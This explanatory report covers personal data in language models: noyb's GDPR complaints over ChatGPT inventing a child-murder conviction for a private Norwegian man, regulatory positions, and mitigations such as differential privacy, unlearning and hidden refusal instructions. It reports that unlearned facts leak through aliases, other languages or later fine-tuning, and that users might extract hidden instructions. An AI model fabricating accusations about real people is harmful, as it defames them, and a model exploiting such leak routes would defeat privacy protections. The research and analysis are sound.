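Two complaints by noyb, a privacy organization in Vienna, show how developers respond in practice. The first, from April 2024, was about ChatGPT repeatedly giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure. Fortune (2024) identified him as noyb's co-founder, Max Schrems.

According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date. It could block answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking all information about him. For a public figure, that would also hide facts people have good reason to look up. OpenAI reportedly answered his access request with only his account information, according to datenschutz notizen.

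A wrong birthday reveals almost nothing about the training data, since a model can get the date wrong whether or not it was trained on the right one.

### An invented crime

The second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who isn't a public figure. He asked ChatGPT who he was, and it replied that he had been convicted of murdering two of his children. He has never been accused of a crime. In its complaint to Norway's data-protection authority, noyb (2025) asked for an order requiring OpenAI to delete the statement and adjust the model, and suggested a fine. noyb reports that OpenAI had answered Holmen's own complaint with a template.

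The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and companies must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data. A false statement about a named man is still information relating to him. The EDPB likewise says personal data can include inaccurate data that a model has inferred statistically. If OpenAI is responsible for the output about Holmen and failed to take those steps, it could have breached this duty even if no page about him was in the training data.

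ChatGPT's story got his home town and the number and sex of his children right, and noyb considers the age gap it gave between them eerily close to the real one. These details could come from something the model had learned about him, but chance is also a plausible explanation. Suppose a model that knows nothing about anyone guesses the right town for 5% of people and the right number of sons and daughters for 10%. If a million people ask about themselves and the guesses are independent, about 5,000 will find both correct. The few who also get a horrifying story are the most likely to complain. The complaint reports one answer and no control names, so it can't show which explanation is right.

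The accuracy rule requires developers to take reasonable steps, not to be right every time, so noyb goes too far in treating OpenAI's warning that answers may be inaccurate as an admission that its model can't comply with the law. But the warning probably isn't enough either. ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance* quotes an EDPB task force's finding that such transparency measures don't satisfy the rule. It remains unclear what other steps are reasonable, but developers can already train assistants to decline questions about unfamiliar names, which makes a confident invention about a private person harder to excuse.

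### Where the complaints stand

Neither complaint has a published decision on noyb's case pages. Both went to Ireland's Data Protection Commission because OpenAI has its European base in Dublin. In Holmen's case, noyb had tried to prevent this by arguing that OpenAI's US company makes the real decisions. The Irish authority was leading the case by June 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending in late November 2026. noyb's page for the birthday complaint, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, listed that case as pending around the end of 2025, with no new entry since January 2025.

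Some complaints end without a ruling. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes another complaint about OpenAI, first lodged in the Netherlands, that was settled and withdrawn. A settlement may satisfy the person who complained, but Orla can't learn from it how the authority would decide her case.

Chiara (2025) reports that Italy's data-protection authority found several breaches by OpenAI in November 2024, including of the accuracy rule, and fined it €15 million. The decision could still be challenged in court. In May 2026, four Canadian regulators concluded that OpenAI had broken privacy laws in developing and launching ChatGPT, after examining seven issues that included accuracy (PPC Land, 2026). Dataconomy reports that OpenAI promised to explain within six months how users can contest inaccurate answers.

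### Proposed changes in the EU and the position in the United States

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for a company that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person. This might affect Orla's forum posts more than her newspaper profile, because the profile gives her name, while a developer could argue that it has no way of knowing who "feltandwire" is.

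The proposal would also confirm that developers can rely on their "legitimate interests" as a legal ground for training AI on personal data. The EDPB already accepts this in principle, provided that the training is necessary and people's rights don't outweigh the developer's interests. Governments were still discussing AI companies' interests in September 2026, when a negotiating document from Ireland's presidency of the EU's Council was leaked. *AI* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, describes the Irish proposal, which has not been adopted, as putting the companies' profits ahead of fundamental rights.

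In the United States, Orla's rights would depend largely on the state she lived in. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) warned that Hamburg's view could lead the US and EU to diverge. California then took the opposite position, amending its privacy law in 2024 to state that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. But unlike the GDPR, California's law excludes much publicly available information, so Orla's newspaper profile might give her no rights there, even if a model could reproduce it.

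### For and against public recognition tools

People can't easily use these rights if they don't know what a model outputs about them. Staufer and Morehouse compare checking a model to searching for one's own name online, which many people already do. Staufer and colleagues report that 60% of the EU residents surveyed were interested in a tool for this, and that most LMP2 users wanted to be able to correct or erase what it found. A tool that saves the prompts, the model version and the results for control names would also produce the kind of evidence the CNIL suggests developers ask for.

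Hamburg's case depends partly on the effort needed to get personal data out of a model. Public tools could make that argument harder to maintain, because they let anyone type a name into a website and query 13 models at once.

The same website lets an employer, a landlord or a stalker look up somebody else. Even a self-audit discloses personal data, since LMP2 has to send the person's name and the first letters of the answers to the model's provider. LMP2's participants agreed to that, but people looked up by somebody else don't get to choose. A site could require proof of identity, but it would then have to collect more personal data, and a passport wouldn't show which of two namesakes a model was describing.

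Defenders can rightly reply that anyone can already ask a chatbot the same question, but a recognition site makes it easier to check many names, and its scores can make guesses look like findings. Staufer and colleagues also warn that an audit can identify a problem without giving the person a way to fix it. These tools are easiest to justify when they show results only to the person tested, include control names and explain how to contact the developer. Public leaderboards and open searches are harder to justify, especially for private people. Models know least about them, so a landlord who looks up Orla may well read about the university rower or a piano technician who doesn't exist.

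## Limiting what a model reveals about a person

A developer can limit what a model reveals about Orla Venstrup by editing the training data, changing the training procedure, altering the trained weights or filtering the product's answers. Each measure needs its own test, because a filter can keep her out of the product's answers without changing the weights.

### Removing repeated pages

Deduplication means deleting repeated copies of a text before training. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that models generated a sequence with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one with a single copy. If the rate grows with the cube of the number of copies (10³ = 1,000), cutting three copies of Orla's newspaper profile to one would make the model about 27 times less likely to reproduce it. They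 also found that methods for detecting memorized text did little better than chance on sequences without duplicates.

Deduplication still leaves one copy of everything. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) points out that this isn't enough for bank passwords or medical records, which should never be in the data. Three different articles about Orla would also all remain, because their wording differs.

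To check the effect of deduplication, a developer can train two small models, one on the original data and one on the deduplicated data, and compare how often each completes passages that had many copies in the original. A recognition probe is less suitable because it may give the same result for both models if many different pages describe the person.

### Deleting names and contact details

Software can find and delete email addresses and phone numbers fairly easily because they have regular formats, but names are harder. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2025) introduces AmBench, a test built from about 12,000 real names that are one letter away from the name of a place, organization, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. The surname Adomite, for example, is one letter away from the mineral adamite. The researchers put the names into two-sentence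 texts, such as one about finding traces of Adomite at a work site, and had 12 models pick out the personal details.

| Model | Common names found | Ambiguous names found | Mineral-like names found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.6% | 82% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3% | 78% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 97.4% | 62% | 12% |

Even the best model missed or misread nearly 20% of the ambiguous names. Newer models probably do better, as later generations generally did in the study. The sentences were ambiguous by design and gave fewer clues than ordinary web pages usually do. Human volunteers recognized only 66% of the ambiguous names they saw.

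But a filter has to find a name every time it appears. If it misses 2% of mentions at random and a name appears once on each of 50 pages, the chance that at least one page keeps the name is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. Orla's surname might be unusually easy to miss, because many Danish villages have names ending in "-strup". Her username might be even easier to miss. GPT-5-mini found 37% of Reddit usernames that look like ordinary hyphenated phrases, compared with 87% of the usernames of the most active accounts.

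Even when the filter works, the profile still describes a woman who built boats and restored a cinema's player piano, and another page may connect those details to her. Deletion can also expose other people. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports that removing some email addresses from the training data and retraining the model could make others extractable.

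A developer can measure the filter by planting invented names in the raw data and counting how many remain after filtering. The invented names should include some that resemble places and products, since a test with only common names would make almost any filter look good.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the trained model. Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many different models. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models,

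P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means that adding or removing a record barely changes the probability of any outcome, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits how much each record can change the weights in one training step, then adds random noise to the combined change.

This definition directly limits membership inference. Let D be the data with Orla's profile, D′ the same data without it, and S the set of models for which a test flags the profile. Then P[M(D) ∈ S] is the test's true-positive rate and P[M(D′) ∈ S] is its false-positive rate, so

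TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

*That which we call private* (2019) uses this form of the bound. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) shows that limiting a test's false positive and false negative rates in this way is equivalent to differential privacy.

With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.39. At a false-positive rate of 1% and a negligible δ, no test can have a true-positive rate above 7.4%. A flag can multiply the odds that the profile was in the data by at most 7.4, which would raise a 5% chance to 28% and an even chance to 88%. So a guarantee with ε = 2 still allows fairly strong evidence that a profile was in the data.

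The bound holds for every text and every test, including tests not yet invented. Ordinary tests may score below it even on a model trained without differential privacy, as Banaei and colleagues found. A low membership score therefore doesn't show that a developer used differential privacy correctly. A score clearly above the bound on randomly planted texts would show that something had gone wrong, but confirming the guarantee requires checking the training code and the noise.

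### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, as the largest open model fully pretrained with differential privacy. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

To test for memorization, Google gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. It never did, even counting outputs that differed by up to 10%. But *Gemma 2* (2024) reports that models trained on similar data without differential privacy reproduced fewer than 0.1% of the samples in this kind of test, so a model without it would also have failed to reproduce nearly all of them.

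In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi used a harder set of about 14,500 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B. Google's guarantee covers single sequences, so this result doesn't contradict it, but it shows why a memorization test should include repeated text. They also tried 200 prompts asking for contact details under common first names. Two answers matched real people's details, but nobody can tell without the training data whether the model had memorized them.

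VaultGemma's privacy protections greatly reduced its factual knowledge. It scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B and 6.0% for a GPT-2 model from 2019. Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, which may explain part of the gap.

The model often makes false statements about what it hasn't learned. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write articles on science topics and checked the claims against Wikipedia. On average, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% of Gemma 3 1B's. A model trained this way may therefore describe a false career for Orla instead of the real one, so a recognition probe still needs control names.

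In a separate experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts. With ε at 13 or below, the model learned none of them, even those it saw 900 times. VaultGemma did learn some facts at ε = 2, so the result doesn't directly apply to large-scale training. One likely reason is that VaultGemma processed about 518,000 sequences per step, which makes the noise smaller relative to what the sequences have in common.

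### Why one person needs more than one sequence's protection

Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, explain that it essentially doesn't know a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that appears in many. A person with information in k sequences gets a weaker guarantee. *User-Level Differential Privacy With Few Examples Per User* (2023) gives the standard formula:

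ε′ = kε and δ′ = δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

For VaultGemma, the bound on a membership test loosens quickly:

| Sequences about the person | ε′ | Highest possible TPR at a 1% FPR | Highest possible TPR at a 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 4 | 55% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 6 | No useful limit | 40% |
| 4 | 8 | No useful limit | No useful limit |

At 13 sequences, δ′ exceeds 1 and the formula guarantees nothing. Real tests would probably perform much worse than these worst-case limits allow. But even a single page can count as several sequences, because Google's pipeline could sample one document up to seven times and the guarantee treats each repeat as a separate sequence. For most sources, the pipeline sampled a document fewer than three times. If Orla's forum posts come to 500,000 tokens, they fill at least 489 sequences.

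*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) studies a stronger guarantee that covers all of one user's records. This is practical when a developer fine-tunes a model on a forum with user accounts. In a web crawl, nothing labels the newspaper profile, the trade directory and the posts by "feltandwire" as belonging to one person, so the developer would have to identify Orla across the web to protect her.

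### Unlearning a person

Once a model exists, the cleanest way to remove Orla is to retrain it without her pages, which is very expensive for a large model. Unlearning methods instead adjust the existing weights, ideally until the model behaves like a retrained one. A simple method raises the loss on the texts to forget while keeping it low on others, by minimizing

L(texts to keep) − λ · L(texts to forget)

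where λ sets how hard the method pushes. Other methods train the model to express uncertainty or give a different answer, or change the internal activity that a name sets off.

These methods often stop the model from answering the obvious question and leave other routes open. Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, tried to make Llama 3.1 8B forget famous people, then asked about them in nine different ways. The table gives the share of questions that recovered information about the person, for two published methods and the researchers' own:

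| Question | Before unlearning | SimNPO | ReGLU | Researchers' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request for a profile | 77% | 85% | 55% | 13% |
| Alias instead of the name | 89% | 88% | 94% | 22% |
| Question in another language | 84% | 94% | 85% | 33% |
| All nine types | 64% | 75% | 72% | 20% |

ReGLU reduced the success of direct questions but not of questions that used an alias. Across the four published methods, overall recovery ranged from 54% to 75%. The comparison probably favors Mahmood and colleagues' own method, since the others weren't designed to resist indirect questions. The researchers don't claim that their method permanently deletes the information.

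Studies with invented authors found similar leaks. In *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026), new free-form questions still revealed a deleted profile in 74% of cases after a basic unlearning method and 62% after an improved one. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) shows that several unlearned models could reconstruct an author from a description that omitted the name. A tester checking for Orla should therefore also ask who restored the cinema's player piano.

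Further training can also bring back forgotten facts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data tended to restore forgotten content, although the data contained none of it. The study attributes this largely to sentence structure that the data shared with the forgotten content, so training on questions about other people's former jobs might restore the model's knowledge of Orla's boat building. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) suggests a reason. In the networks it analyzed, unrelated training mostly moved the weights back along the path the erasure had taken.

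This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can fine-tune them. Developers can also use fine-tuning to test whether unlearning removed the facts. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) describes work by Deeb and Roger, who fine-tuned models on some of the forgotten facts and found that others came back. A developer could retrain the model on half of the facts about Orla and ask for the other half. If it gives those facts more often than a model that never trained on her pages does, the unlearning only hid them.

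Membership tests can help too, provided that the developer counts an AUC far from 0.5 in either direction as a failure. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More*, aim for an AUC near 0.5, where forgotten texts look like texts the model never saw. An AUC of 0.2 would be as bad as 0.8, because an unnaturally high loss also distinguishes a forgotten text from an unseen one. For a page that appeared once in pretraining, however, the AUC was probably close to 0.5 before the unlearning, so passing this test is weak evidence that the unlearning worked.

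### Namesakes and related people

Unlearning one fact can damage similar ones. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), making a model forget that Paris is the capital of France also weakened its knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain, by 84% as much. *PreUnlearn* (2026) found that the damage is greatest within the same subject and shrinks with distance from the forgotten material.

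The same thing happens with people. Mahmood and colleagues' method also suppressed some musicians it was supposed to leave alone. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, one method led the model to describe an invented true-crime writer, whom it was meant to remember, as an author of fiction. Training on false replacement facts also makes models invent more about unrelated subjects, according to *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026).

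Tan and colleagues found that unlearning one person can also affect what a model says about people with similar names, so they train the model to keep its old behavior for names that share parts with the target's. That could protect someone named Orla Vestergaard, but not the university rower, who has the same name as the tuner. Their method recognizes its target by name and may work less well on aliases and indirect mentions. The model could therefore stop answering questions about the rower but still answer one that refers to the tuner only as "the town's piano tuner".

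A developer should test for this damage before and after the unlearning by asking the model about namesakes, people with similar names and others in the same trade. An average score on general knowledge could barely change even if the model lost everything it knew about the rower.

### Refusals and filters

A developer can also limit what a product reveals without changing the model's weights, most simply by adding an instruction that users don't see. *Cortex* (2026) includes such an instruction as a comparison for its own method. The instruction tells a small Qwen model to claim that it has never heard of ten famous people, including Confucius and Justin Bieber, and never to reveal the instruction. Because the weights are unchanged, anyone who runs the model without the instruction can still ask about Confucius as usual.

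An instruction naming Orla would also put her name into every conversation, where a persistent user might get the model to repeat it. A filter on the model's output avoids this, but it can block answers about other people with the same name, as the "David Mayer" error in ChatGPT did, or miss an answer that doesn't name her. Training the model to decline questions about private people covers people who aren't on any list, but it can leave the facts in the weights.

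The right way to test an instruction or a filter is to question the finished product, using the person's name, username, descriptions of them and other languages. Measuring loss on the underlying model would show no effect, even if the instruction or filter worked perfectly. For a false accusation or a leaked address, a filter is still the sensible first step, because the developer can add it within hours and remove it if it hides information about someone else with the same name.
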